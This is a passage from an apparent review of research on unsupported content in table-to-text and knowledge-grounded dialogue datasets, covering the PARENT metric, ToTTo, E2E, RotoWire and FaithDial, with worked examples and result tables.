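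The fourth step measures how much of the table the output covers. For each of the table's $K$ entries, it finds the longest sequence of the entry's words that appears in the output in the same order, and divides its length by the length of the entry. $E_r(T)$ is the average over all entries. The final score is

$$E_r = E_r(R)^{1-\lambda}\, E_r(T)^{\lambda}, \qquad \text{PARENT} = \frac{2\,E_p\,E_r}{E_p + E_r}.$$

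The weight $\lambda$ determines how much recall of the table counts compared with recall of the reference. Without human ratings to tune it, Dhingra and colleagues set $1-\lambda$ to the share of the table that the reference covers. The average $\lambda$ on WikiBio is 0.6. The two recalls are multiplied, so a system must do well on both, and one that copies out the table without forming a sentence scores low.

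### A small case by hand

Suppose Dahlquist's infobox had only three entries: the name "Michael Dahlquist", the birthplace "Seattle" and the occupation "drummer". The reference is "Dahlquist was a drummer in Silkworm". We count only single words to keep the arithmetic short.

One output is "Dahlquist was a drummer in Blondie", which names the wrong band. Five of its six words match the reference, and "Blondie" is in neither the reference nor the box, so precision is 5/6, or 0.83. Only "Dahlquist" and "drummer" occur in both the reference and the box. The output contains both words, so its recall against the reference is 1. It contains half of the name, none of the birthplace and all of the occupation, so its recall against the box is (0.5 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.5. The reference has the same recall against the box, so $\lambda$ is 0.5. Combined recall is $\sqrt{1 \times 0.5}$, or 0.71, and the final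 score is 0.77.

| Output | Precision | Recall, reference | Recall, box | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dahlquist was a drummer in Blondie | 0.83 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Dahlquist was a drummer | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Dahlquist was a drummer from Seattle | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The ranking is the same as for the full sentences, but the false band name lowers the score surprisingly little. The first and last outputs have equal precision because "from", like "Blondie", is in neither the reference nor the box and loses just as much credit. Their scores differ only because they cover different amounts of the box.

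### How well PARENT agrees with people

Dhingra and colleagues compared each metric's scores with scores derived from crowd workers' choices, once across four types of system and once across 13 settings of the pointer-generator that differed mainly in how the model searched for its output. The second test is harder, but closer to how developers use metrics when they tune a system. The table gives the correlations. A negative correlation means that the metric tends to give higher scores to the systems people liked less.

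| Metric | Four types of system | 13 settings of one model |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.52 | −0.59 |
| BLEU | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Information extraction | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| PARENT | 0.91 | 0.76 |

A developer who tuned the model by ROUGE would tend to choose a worse setting. The information-extraction metric did as well as PARENT in the harder test, but it relies on a second model, which must be trained first, to turn each output back into table entries and check them against the box. PARENT's average correlation over the two tests fell from 0.84 to 0.17 without the entailment probability, and to 0.33 without the recall against the table.

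Of the 13 settings, BLEU scores matched the crowd workers' judgments least when the researchers used only references that the infobox fully supports. These references leave out much of the infobox, so BLEU, unlike the crowd workers, penalized systems that reported more of it.

PARENT is much less reliable for individual sentences. When used to pick the better of two outputs, it matched the crowd worker's choice in about 60% of cases, compared with 56% for BLEU and 50% for guessing. Only one worker judged each pair, so some of the disagreement is probably noise in the human choices.

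It also has trouble with paraphrase. The simpler version gives no credit for a correct synonym unless the reference uses it. The version based on training pairs did better on WebNLG, a dataset whose references people wrote from the data with more paraphrasing, but it did worse on WikiBio.

PARENT checks which words appear but not how they relate to each other. Rebuffel and colleagues (2020) note that in a basketball table, a sentence that credits James Harden with 20 points could score well if any player had scored 20. PARENT also gives full credit for matching a word in the reference that the table doesn't support. Dhingra and colleagues defend this, arguing that a system is very unlikely to produce an unsupported word like "Silkworm" by chance. That assumption is less safe for a model pretrained on Wikipedia, which may have been trained on the reference sentence itself.

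### Training a model on PARENT

Rebuffel and colleagues wanted a training signal that, unlike the ordinary loss, doesn't reward a model for reproducing every word of the reference, so they used reinforcement learning with PARENT as the reward.

They first trained a model in the ordinary way. Then, for each box, the model wrote a sentence $Y^c$ by sampling and a baseline sentence $Y^b$ by always taking its most likely next word. The reward was the difference

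$$r(Y^c) = \text{PARENT}(Y^c) - \text{PARENT}(Y^b),$$

and the new loss was

$$\mathcal{L}_{rl} = -\,r(Y^c) \sum_t \log f(y^c_t \mid y^c_{t-1}, \dots, y^c_1, T),$$

where $f$ is the probability that the model gave to each word of its own sampled sentence. If that sentence beats the baseline, training makes it more likely, and if it does worse, training makes it less likely. Subtracting the baseline matters because boxes with faithful references tend to produce high scores however little the model has improved.

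A model trained only on a metric can learn to raise the score without writing better text, so the researchers kept some of the ordinary loss, giving it a weight of 0.1 and the new loss 0.9. Raising the new loss's weight to 0.9987, as in earlier work, increased PARENT further, but BLEU fell to less than half of what previous models had achieved and the sentences became much less fluent. The researchers also left coverage of the table out of the reward, partly because a biography's first sentence shouldn't list everything in the table.

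The models were trained to increase their PARENT scores, and the gains on that metric were modest. With a recurrent network, precision rose from 78.7 to 80.0 and the overall score from 55.1 to 56.7. The average output grew from 19.2 to 19.8 words, so the gain in precision didn't come from shorter outputs. With a Transformer, precision rose from 80.0 to 80.4, which was not a significant change.

Human ratings were more favourable. People judged 72.6% of the recurrent network's sentences to be supported, compared with 58.3% for an earlier system trained with a reward based partly on BLEU and 32.1% for the references. But nobody rated the same network without the extra training, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from PARENT.

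The 2021 paper by Rebuffel and colleagues separates supported from unsupported words within each reference. Its model has three parallel decoding networks. One trains only on words that a program labels as supported, another only on unsupported words, and the third on every word. During generation, the researchers gave the unsupported-word network a weight of 0.1. The share of unsupported words fell from 4.2% for the standard model to 1.4%, while sentences became slightly longer. The same program supplied the training labels and measured the result, but human raters judged 76.6% of the sentences to be supported. Katja Filippova's WikiBio experiment instead gave the model one label for each whole reference.

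### ToTTo: rewriting the references

In *ToTTo*, Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) repaired the references before training. They argued that noisy references make it hard to tell a model's weaknesses from faults in its data. Their dataset has 120,761 training examples from Wikipedia tables on many subjects, excluding infoboxes to avoid overlap with WikiBio.

The researchers first paired tables with sentences using simple rules, such as whether both contained the same number of at least three digits. Annotators then highlighted the cells that supported the sentence and deleted every phrase that the table did not support. They replaced pronouns and other unclear subjects with names, and a second group corrected the grammar. In one original sentence, a runner was selected for the 1995 World Championships after winning a German under-23 title. The table doesn't mention that win, so the final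 reference omits it: "Gabriele Becker competed at the 1995 World Championships both individually and in the relay."

The researchers dropped about 30% of the automatically matched pairs because the table supported no part of the sentence. Annotators deleted something from 85.3% of the remaining sentences, which reduced the average length from 26.6 words to 15.9. Three annotators chose exactly the same supporting cells in 74% of cases, with a kappa of 0.86. Annotators may find it easier to agree on which cells support a sentence than on whether a whole sentence follows from an infobox.

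Raters then checked 500 outputs from each of two models, both Transformers initialized from BERT. They counted a sentence as faithful only if the table or one of the references supported everything in it. They judged 93.6% of the references faithful, compared with 76.2% and 73.6% of the models' sentences. On tables with column headings that were not in the training data, the models scored 74.2% and 66.6%.

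On ToTTo, the models wrote unfaithful sentences about four times as often as the annotators, whereas on WikiBio, models were more faithful than their references. Unsupported content in the references can't explain most of the ToTTo errors. Parikh and colleagues present these errors as strong evidence that models struggle with faithfulness even when the references are clean.

The examples include words such as "first" and "winning" that sound plausible but have no basis in the table. One reference reports that Western Province lost the 1939 Currie Cup, a South African rugby competition, by 17–6. The model wrote that this was the first Currie Cup and that Western Province won. Another output gave an album's position on the gospel chart as its position on the main Billboard chart. In these errors, the model mostly misrepresented information it had.

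Some of the other errors come from a mismatch that the researchers reintroduced. Annotators saw the whole table, but the best-performing models received only the highlighted cells, their headings and the titles of the page and section. In a sample of 100 references, 21% required reasoning, such as counting or comparing rows. One reference mentions six races in the 1956 motorcycle season, which a reader can get by counting the table's rows. The model, which may not have received enough of the table to count them, wrote "eight".

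The titles had a similar effect. With them, a model correctly said that Pillarella played Tommy in the film *Pizza Bagel*, but without them it said Harris did. The reference was the same in both cases, but removing the titles from the source left some of its information unsupported. Giving a model the full table didn't solve the problem, because the scores dropped sharply, with BLEU falling from 43.9 to 26.8.

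Rebuffel and colleagues (2021) trained on the original, uncorrected sentences. Raters judged 20.6% of a standard model's outputs fully supported by the table, compared with 55.9% for the model with three decoding networks. Judging from the percentages, they seem to have rated only 34 outputs per model. They also judged 79.4% of the original references fully supported, which is hard to reconcile with the deletions that Parikh and colleagues' annotators made, unless the raters saw the corrected versions. The standard model's 20.6% is far below the 76.2% for the model trained on corrected references, but that model was also pretrained and its raters applied a different rule. Neither team trained the same model on both sets of sentences, which would have measured the effect of the corrections directly.

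*Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (2024) reports that ToTTo's inputs are often faulty too, and focuses on repairing them instead of the references. It cites earlier work that found annotators did not always highlight the cells that the target sentence needs. A model given only the highlighted cells then has to generate the missing facts without support from its input, as it would with a WikiBio box.

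## Restaurant descriptions and basketball reports: correcting mismatched pairs

For two datasets, E2E and RotoWire, researchers trained the same model on both the original and the corrected data, which nobody did with ToTTo's sentences. E2E pairs short lists of facts about restaurants with descriptions by crowd workers, and the team that corrected it changed the lists. RotoWire pairs basketball statistics with journalists' reports, which one researcher trimmed to fit the statistics.

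### Restaurant descriptions and the slot error rate

Each source in E2E is a list of up to eight attributes of a restaurant, such as its name, type of food, price range and area. Crowd workers wrote the references, about eight per list on average. In *E2E Refined Dataset*, Toyama, Sudoh and Nakamura (2022) give the example of a list for The Punter, a moderately priced, family-friendly coffee shop near Café Sicilia that serves English food and has a customer rating of 1 out of 5. The worker's description gives the correct rating, but wrongly says that the shop is cheap, adds that it is in the city centre, and leaves out the type of food.

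The slot error rate (SER) counts all three kinds of mismatch, where a slot is one attribute in the list:

$$\text{SER} = \frac{\text{added} + \text{missing} + \text{wrong values}}{\text{number of slots}}.$$

The Punter's list fills seven slots, so the rate for this pair is 3/7, or 43%. *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser, 2019) reports a rate of 17.69% in E2E's training data and about 11.5% in its validation and test data. The rate counts omissions and additions equally, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the references contain much unsupported content.

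While ToTTo's annotators had rewritten the sentences to fit the tables, Dušek and colleagues rewrote the lists to fit the descriptions. Their script searched each description for phrases that express an attribute and built a new list from what it found. For The Punter, a perfect script would delete the food, add the city centre and change the price to cheap. A program can do this for tens of thousands of pairs, whereas rewriting the descriptions would require human annotators.

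When the researchers checked 200 corrected training pairs by hand, they found that the script had misread something in 39 of them. In one pair, a worker had written that a coffee shop called Cotto had "a price range of £20", where the list gave less than £20. The script didn't recognize the phrase and deleted the price from the list. The reference now states a price that is missing from the source, the kind of mismatch that can lead models to add unsupported content.

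### What the corrected lists changed

Dušek and colleagues trained two types of model on the original and on the corrected pairs. TGen is a standard recurrent network with an optional reranker, which picks the candidate description that seems to match the list best. SC-LSTM has a learned gate that controls which parts of the list it expresses.

On the original test set, the corrected training data reduced TGen's slot error rate from 15.94% to 0.97% without the reranker, and from 4.27% to 0.12% with it. The paper's abstract reports the second reduction as a 97% improvement. Correcting the data reduced errors more than adding the reranker did. SC-LSTM's slot error rate fell only from 31.51% to 29.37%. The researchers suspect that SC-LSTM needs more of the values replaced by placeholders than the E2E data allowed.

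Nearly all of TGen's errors were omissions, so these results support the claim that unsupported references cause unsupported outputs less strongly than they seem to. To find out which corrections mattered, the researchers made two partly corrected training sets. In one they corrected the lists only where a description had added a fact, and in the other only where it had left one out. The table gives the results for TGen without the reranker on the original test set, as percentages of slots.

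| Corrections to the training data | Added | Missing | Wrong value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 15.77 | 0.11 | 15.94 |
| Added facts only | 0.01 | 13.08 | 0.00 | 13.09 |
| Omissions only | 0.14 | 2.26 | 0.22 | 2.61 |
| All | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.97 |

Correcting the omissions in the training data removed most of the error, but correcting the added facts did not. The researchers saw the same pattern when they manually checked 100 outputs per training set, blind and this time with the reranker. They found 22 omissions from the model trained on the original data, 23 after correcting only the added facts, one after correcting only the omissions, and none after correcting both. They found no added facts in any of the 400 outputs.

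The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence about added content. It better supports the broader idea that models copy any mismatch in their references, because the loss argument also applies to omissions.

### Why the models added so little

TGen almost never added a fact, even though the training references often did. Toyama and colleagues checked the whole dataset by hand and counted 10,931 omissions and 10,028 additions in the original training data, but only 16 additions in the test data. Dušek and colleagues report that the test lists average 6.91 attributes, compared with 5.52 in training, and that many of them contain all eight. A model can't add an attribute to a list that already has every one, so the habit would hardly have shown up on the original test set.

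The figures on the corrected test set are more informative because its lists are more varied. When TGen was trained on the original data and run without the reranker, 0.34% of slots were additions. Correcting only the added facts in the training data reduced this to 0.02%, while correcting only the omissions raised it to 0.43%. With the reranker, the rate was 0.40% with the original data, 0.05% after correcting only the added facts, and 0.37% after correcting only the omissions.

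Dušek and colleagues write that correcting the omissions reduced both additions and omissions, but their detailed figures show fewer additions only in some settings. Correcting the added facts lowered the rate of additions for all three versions of TGen on both test sets. We would expect this if models learn to add unsupported facts from references that contain them, though the rates are so small that the reduction amounts to a handful of slots in a thousand.

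The script also corrected additions less thoroughly than omissions. Toyama and colleagues counted 4,475 additions, 5,795 wrong values and only 23 omissions remaining in the corrected training data. Part of this difference may come from how the two teams labelled values such as prices, but a script that deletes any attribute it fails to find will leave additions behind, as it did with Cotto's price.

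Dušek and colleagues raise another problem, that correction made the inputs more diverse. Descriptions that had shared one list now often had different lists, so the number of distinct lists in the training data rose from 4,862 to 8,362. This happened even though the number of descriptions fell from 42,061 to 33,525, because the researchers had removed pairs that overlapped with the test set. A model that sees more distinct lists may learn to follow a list more closely whether or not the pairs match better.

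They argue that accuracy matters more than diversity, because models trained on corrected data also did better on the corrected test set, where the inputs are equally varied. This doesn't really separate the two explanations, since the corrected training data was both more accurate and more diverse in every comparison. They also suggest that correcting omissions may have worked partly by providing more complex examples, and they leave separating the two effects to future work.

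Correcting the list of attributes works in E2E because a few attributes cover nearly everything a restaurant description is likely to state. This is much harder for a basketball report, which may mention injuries, last week's results or the next opponent.

### Basketball reports and a way to check them

Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, built RotoWire to test whether models could write longer texts from larger tables. Each of its roughly 4,900 pairs covers one NBA game. The source contains, on average, 628 records, each giving a player or team, a type of statistic and a value. The reference is a professional's report of about 337 words for fans of fantasy basketball, who follow players' statistics closely. The researchers chose this genre partly because such reports should mainly convey what is in the data.

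The researchers also collected 10,900 reports written by fans for other fans. All their models did very badly on these, with a best BLEU score of 1.78, which they presume was partly because many of the reports dwell on things outside the statistics. They concentrated on the professional reports.

Because overlap metrics reward fluent text more than correct text, they proposed to check a report by extracting its facts. A program first finds each name and number that occur in the same sentence, for example "Miami Heat" and "95". A classifier then predicts which statistic connects them, here points scored, or decides that none does. PARENT gives a word credit wherever it occurs in a table, but this check ties each number to a particular player or team. It produces three scores:

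- Relation generation is the share of the extracted facts that match the table.
- Content selection measures how far the facts in the model's report overlap with those in the journalist's.
- Content ordering compares the order in which the two reports present their facts.

On relation generation, the journalists' reports scored 92% on the validation data, presumably below 100% mostly because the extractor makes mistakes. The best neural model scored 71%, a simpler one 47%, and a program that filled in templates 99%. But the template program had a lower BLEU score than the best neural model, 6.9 compared with 14.5.

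The check missed an error in the template program's reports. Every report ended by saying that one team would next play at home against the Dallas Mavericks and the other would travel to play the Bulls. This was false for almost every game, yet the program scored 99% because the extractor only looks for the types of fact that the table contains. Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, explain that extraction models learn only from facts in the input and never see an example of a hallucination. They had annotators mark errors instead. In one neural system's report on a game between Memphis and Phoenix, the errors included the wrong day of the week and the wrong arena. RotoWire's statistics include neither the day nor the arena.

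Thomson and colleagues had annotators judge whether a statement was true in the world, using any source, rather than whether the statistics supported it. One reason is that a Memphis Grizzlies home game is very probably in Memphis, but the data doesn't guarantee it because the league plays some games abroad. A strict test of support would therefore always count "in Memphis" as an error. Thomson and colleagues also found that when neural systems made claims that annotators couldn't check, such as claims about a player's ambitions, the claims were almost always false.

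### What the statistics leave out

Hongmin Wang estimated in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* that about 40% of the content of RotoWire's reports can't be matched directly to the statistics. Wang read 30 randomly chosen reports, found 157 instances of unmatched content (about five per report), and sorted them into five kinds.

| Kind of content | Typical case | Share of instances |
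|---|---|---|
| History | a team's last seven results, a player's season average | 43.9% |
| Schedule | the next opponent | 21.0% |
| Events during the game | a winning shot with one second left | 14.7% |
| Inference or judgement | a player carried the team | 14.7% |
| Totals over several players | the combined points of two stars | 5.7% |

The table supports some of this content indirectly. A reader can add up two players' points, and some of the judgements may be fair inferences. But history and schedule make up almost two thirds of the instances, and a reader can't work out next week's opponent from the statistics of one game.

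### Trimming the reports

Wang took the opposite approach to Dušek and colleagues and removed the unsupported content from the reports. A program tried to match each number in a report to a record in the table, using patterns such as "furnished 12 points" and linking each pronoun to the player or team mentioned last. It kept a run of consecutive sentences about the same player or team if at least one number in the run matched the table, and removed the other runs. Filters that other researchers have applied to news summaries can discard whole pairs, but this method kept most reports in shortened form and dropped only those that described fewer than five records.

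The rule is lenient and can keep a sentence about a player's injury if the next sentence correctly gives his points. Wang estimates that the matching found 95% of the table's facts in the reports and that 98% of its matches were correct.

Wang also added figures calculated from the existing ones to the tables, such as a team's total shots, its combined points over several quarters and the gap between the two teams in each quarter, so that fewer numbers in the reports lacked a source. The resulting dataset, RotoWire-FG (for "fact grounding"), adds newer games and has about 7,500 pairs. The trimming reduced the average report from 334 words to 206, but the larger tables slightly raised the average number of table facts in a report, from 27.2 to 28.5.

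To isolate the effect of trimming, Wang trained three existing models on trimmed reports, kept all other settings the same, and tested them on the original test set. The first is a basic model that can copy numbers from the table. The second selects the records to mention before it writes, and the third keeps a memory of each player and team.

| Model | Relation generation | Facts per report | BLEU |
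|---|---|---|---|
| Basic copying | 74.8% → 79.9% | 23.7 → 23.4 | 14.2 → 8.7 |
| Content planning | 87.5% → 91.5% | 34.3 → 33.5 | 16.5 → 10.3 |
| Entity memory | 91.9% → 93.1% | 21.5 → 30.7 | 16.1 → 10.2 |

All three models became more accurate about the numbers in the table, and their outputs became much shorter. BLEU penalizes outputs shorter than the reference, and the size of the penalty implies that the new outputs were 61% to 67% as long as the untrimmed reports. The trimmed reports are 62% as long as the untrimmed ones, so the models apparently learned the new length. The first two models stated almost as many table facts as before and got more of them right, so writing less does not fully explain their drop in errors.

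Wang's explanation is that numbers without a source interfere with learning when to copy a number and from where. This is a separate benefit from adding fewer unsupported facts, which the relation-generation score can't measure because the extractor ignores most unsupported facts. The closest evidence on such additions is a manual check of 246 sentences from the content-planning model after training on RotoWire-FG, which found that 3% were ungrounded and 12% contained wrong claims. In the journalists' original reports, more than a third of sentences would be ungrounded if the 30 reports Wang read were of average length. Wang did not do the same check on a model trained on the untrimmed reports, so it is uncertain how much the trimming reduced the additions.

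The trimming made one model's reports more repetitive. The entity-memory model's original outputs already tended to be alike, and after the trimming its reports became nearly identical, opening with the score and then naming the team that "were the superior shooters".

Thomson, Reiter and Sripada (2020) found in *SportSett:Basketball* that RotoWire and RotoWire-FG both contain several reports on some games, split across different parts of the data, so models were tested on some games from their training set. This affects models trained on trimmed and untrimmed reports alike, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

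### Adding the missing statistics instead

Thomson, Zhao and Sripada (2020), in *Studying the Impact of Filling Information Gaps on the Output Quality*, object that a model trained on trimmed reports no longer writes some of the genre's most common sentences, such as the one about each team's next opponent. They think the task should stay as close as possible to what a journalist does, so they kept the reports whole and also gave the model the date, stadium and attendance of the game, and the date, place and teams of each side's next game.

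Thomson and colleagues trained the same system ten times on the old inputs and ten times on the new ones, and extended the extraction check to also recognize facts such as the day of the week. Relation generation rose from 0.70 to 0.75, compared with 0.92 for the journalists' reports, while BLEU didn't change significantly. The gain is about as large as that from trimming, though the two experiments used different systems, test games and extractors. They add that nobody has yet shown whether these extraction scores agree with human judgement of the texts.

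Their method can cover the schedule, which made up a fifth of the content that Wang found missing, but it would struggle with the much larger share that concerns history. A journalist may write that a player scored at least 20 points in three of his last five games, and a table listing every such combination would be impractically large. The alternative is to supply the raw results of earlier games and rely on the model to do the arithmetic. Thomson and colleagues doubted in 2020 that models could do this, when even GPT-3 managed only simple addition and subtraction, but language models have since become far better at arithmetic.

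Most research has continued to use the untrimmed reports. *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (Osuji, Castro Ferreira and Davis, 2024) examined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2022, of which 14 used RotoWire and two used RotoWire-FG. The mismatch also causes problems when a model has to reconstruct the table from the report, which is how *Map&Make* uses a version of RotoWire. An earlier team had already removed records that the reports don't mention, but the *Map&Make* researchers still found table entries with no basis in the text and had to correct them before testing their method.

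## Knowledge-grounded dialogue: models that add more than their training data

In knowledge-grounded dialogue, a system replies to a person using a given snippet of text. The source is the snippet plus the conversation so far, and the reference is the reply a human participant wrote at that point. People in conversation add opinions and anecdotes, much as journalists add upcoming games to basketball reports, and an encyclopedia snippet rarely supports an anecdote.

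### How crowd workers wrote the replies

For *Wizard of Wikipedia*, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) paired crowd workers, with one as a knowledgeable "wizard" and the other as a curious "apprentice". Before each of the wizard's replies, a search program showed the wizard Wikipedia paragraphs that the apprentice could not see. The wizard selected the most relevant sentence, or an option to use none, and then wrote the reply. The researchers told wizards not to parrot the text but to present it in a fun and engaging way. The dataset has 22,311 conversations on 1,365 topics, including Gouda cheese and podcasts.

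Many wizards wrote the way people usually chat. *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues, 2021) reprints an exchange in which the wizard chose a sentence describing the San Antonio Spurs as a professional basketball team, then replied with a memory of watching them from box seats that belonged to a girlfriend's father.

*A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations* (Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black, 2018) introduced CMU-DoG, a set of 4,112 conversations about 30 films, using documents based on the films' Wikipedia articles. In about half of the conversations, only one worker had the document and had to persuade the other to watch or avoid the film without using personal knowledge. In the rest, both workers had the document, and the instructions asked them to show whether they liked the film. A document can't support a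 worker's own taste, so these instructions asked for unsupported content. Zhou and colleagues rated 1,443 conversations as low quality for sharing so few words with the document, but still trained their models on all of them.

*Topical-Chat* (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of about 11,000 conversations, first released in 2019. Workers read a newspaper article, Wikipedia introductions or fun facts from Reddit, usually in combination, and the two partners sometimes received different material. After each message, they marked where its content came from and could choose "Personal Knowledge" as the source.

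### How much of the human replies the snippets support

Dziri and colleagues audited all three datasets. They sorted replies into five categories from BEGIN, a benchmark that *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (2021) introduced:

- Entailment: the snippet supports everything in the reply, and the reply suits the conversation.
- Uncooperative: the snippet supports the reply, but the reply ignores or misleads the other person.
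- Partial hallucination: the snippet supports only part of the reply.
- Hallucination: the snippet supports none of it.
- Generic: the reply is too vague to convey any information, such as "Sounds good".

Opinions, feelings and personal experiences also count as unsupported.

Two annotators with a background in linguistics judged 200 randomly chosen training replies from each dataset and agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa 0.83 to 0.89). In Wizard of Wikipedia, 62.0% of replies were unsupported, 19.7% fully and 42.3% partly. The totals were similar for CMU-DoG (66.5%) and Topical-Chat (63.9%), but most of the unsupported replies in those datasets were fully unsupported. The researchers had left out Wizard replies for which the worker chose no sentence, so the unsupported share in the full Wizard dataset is probably higher.

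Four crowd workers then judged another 4,000 Wizard replies and found 74.4% fully or partly unsupported. The experts' estimate, from a sample of 200, can be off by about seven percentage points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The crowd workers may have judged more strictly. They also agreed with each other less (a kappa of 0.75) than the experts did.

These rates depend heavily on whether opinions count as unsupported. Opinions, feelings and personal experiences, which the researchers call disclosure, made up 50.9% of the unsupported content in Wizard, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in Topical-Chat. Without those replies, the experts' rate for Wizard falls from 62% to roughly 30%. A reader who wants a friendly conversation may not mind "I love Gouda". But a model that learns from such replies will claim tastes and memories that it doesn't have, even though the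 workers' own remarks were true.

### Whether the models added more than the references

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned three models on each dataset. GPT-2 is a general language model from OpenAI. DoHA is a version of BART that attends to the snippet and the conversation separately. Rashkin and colleagues designed CTRL, a version of GPT-2 with control codes, which are labels that indicate during training how well the snippet supports each reply. The same two annotators judged 200 test replies per model and dataset. The table gives the results for Wizard of Wikipedia as percentages of replies, leaving out generic ones.

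| Writer | Fully unsupported | Partly unsupported | Total unsupported | Supported, cooperative | Supported, uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (references) | 19.7 | 42.3 | 62.0 | 24.1 | 8.5 |
| GPT-2 | 66.0 | 15.2 | 81.2 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| DoHA | 39.6 | 28.9 | 68.5 | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| CTRL | 31.0 | 5.0 | 36.0 | 19.5 | 42.0 |

GPT-2 produced fully or partly unsupported replies 19.2 percentage points more often than the crowd workers. The paper incorrectly describes this as a 19.2% rise in full hallucination. Fully unsupported replies more than tripled, while partly unsupported ones fell by almost two thirds. The workers most often combined something from the snippet with something of their own, whereas GPT-2 usually ignored the snippet.

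One apprentice asked what the wizard thought of cinematography, and the snippet defined the term. GPT-2 responded that it was studying cinematography and had been doing photography for over 15 years. DoHA responded that it enjoyed the art, and CTRL copied almost the whole definition.

CTRL's total is the lowest in the table, but 42% of its replies were uncooperative, mostly because they repeated large parts of the snippet without answering the other person. 19.5% of its replies were both supported and cooperative, compared with 24.1% of the crowd workers' replies.

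The differences were smaller on the other two datasets. The next table gives the total share of unsupported replies.

| Writer | CMU-DoG | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (references) | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Dziri and colleagues conclude that models amplify the unsupported content in their training data, even when designed to prevent it. With about 200 replies in each sample, chance could produce a gap of up to about nine points between a model and its training data. GPT-2's gap was larger than that on all three datasets, DoHA's only on Topical-Chat, and CTRL's on none. The audit therefore shows amplification clearly for GPT-2 and in part for DoHA.

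The comparison is also flawed because, as far as the paper shows, the references came from the training data and the model replies from the test data, so the annotators were not comparing replies to the same messages. Unfamiliar topics may have made the test data harder for the models, but results from Rashkin and colleagues suggest that this mattered little. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wizard, and an entailment model classified 34.2% of its replies as supported on topics that appear in the training data and the same share on topics that don't.

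Those results conflict with the audit in another respect. The same entailment model classified only 23% of the human training replies as supported, so by this measure GPT-2 was more faithful than its references. T5, a pretrained model from Google, scored higher still, at about 45%. The entailment model was trained on general sentence pairs, not dialogue, and may misjudge chatty replies. But Rashkin and colleagues also counted first-person pronouns, which are easy to detect, and found them in 44% of the training replies and about 49% of each model's replies. That is a much smaller rise than the audit found in GPT-2's unsupported replies.

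The size of GPT-2's excess also depends on who annotated the references. If the crowd workers' 74.4% is the better estimate for the references, the excess shrinks to about seven points. But if the crowd workers were stricter, that figure is too small, since they would probably have marked more of GPT-2's replies too.

Dziri and colleagues suggest four reasons why a model might exceed its references, but they did not test any of them:

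- During training a model always continues a human text, but in use it continues its own, so an early invention can lead to further ones.
- The loss makes the model fit bad references too, which can make its behaviour unstable.
- Sampling may pick an unsupported reply even if the model considers a supported one most likely, as in the missing-year example.
- Pretraining on internet text may have taught the model habits that fine-tuning does not remove.

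### FaithDial: rewriting the replies

In *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) trained the same models on original and on corrected replies. They edited Wizard of Wikipedia because its snippets are short, about 27 words on average, and because fewer of its replies are entirely unsupported. They corrected bad replies instead of deleting them because deletion would leave gaps in the conversations or force them to discard whole dialogues.

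Ten trained crowd workers went through 5,649 conversations and labelled each wizard reply. They found 71.4% of replies unsupported to some degree and 20.9% faithful, close to what the crowd workers in the audit found. They then replaced unsupported content with information from the snippet, in their own words because the researchers did not allow copying. They also added content to generic replies and made uncooperative ones fit the conversation.

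The wizard in the edited data is a bot. In one conversation, the apprentice is afraid of sharks and asks whether the wizard surfs. The original wizard says it loves to surf. The edited one explains that a virtual bot can't, sympathizes about the sharks and describes what a surfer does. When a snippet doesn't answer a question, the edited wizard says so and offers something the snippet does contain.

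Workers changed 84.7% of the wizards' replies. They also changed 28.1% of the apprentices' messages, which might otherwise have made no sense after the new replies. Three other workers checked 500 edited replies and judged 94.4% of them faithful.

The researchers fine-tuned T5 on the original Wizard data and on the edited version, which is about a third of the size. They also tried three methods for reducing unsupported content: control codes; loss truncation, which ignores training examples with a high loss; and a contrastive loss, which trains the model to tell faithful replies from unfaithful ones. They could use the contrastive loss only with the edited data. For each model, three people rated each of 200 replies to messages from the edited test set. The raters also scored the faithful replies from 1 to 4 for how cooperative and engaging they were.

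| Training data | Method | Unsupported replies | Cooperative | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary training | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.72 |
| Original | Control codes | 44.2% | 1.97 | 1.33 |
| Original | Loss truncation | 42.5% | 2.87 | 1.83 |
| Edited | Ordinary training | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.33 |
| Edited | Control codes | 20.8% | 2.55 | 2.10 |
| Edited | Loss truncation | 24.2% | 3.59 | 2.03 |
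| Edited | Contrastive loss | 19.9% | 3.79 | 2.60 |

Editing the references cut T5's unsupported replies by more than half. Ordinary training on the edited data left 23.2% of replies unsupported, compared with 42.5% for the better of the two special methods on the original data. Generic replies also fell, from 2.2% to 1.4%, so T5 did not reduce unsupported replies by becoming vague. Cooperativeness and engagingness scores rose too, but raters scored only the faithful replies, so each model's average covers a different set of replies.

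The researchers also used an automatic critic, a classifier that flags unsupported replies. It flagged 46.5% of replies from T5 trained on the original data and 4.3% from T5 trained on the edited data, but human raters found 23.2% of the latter unsupported. The critic was trained with original replies as bad examples and mostly edited replies as good ones, so it may partly be detecting the editors' style, which makes the human ratings safer evidence.

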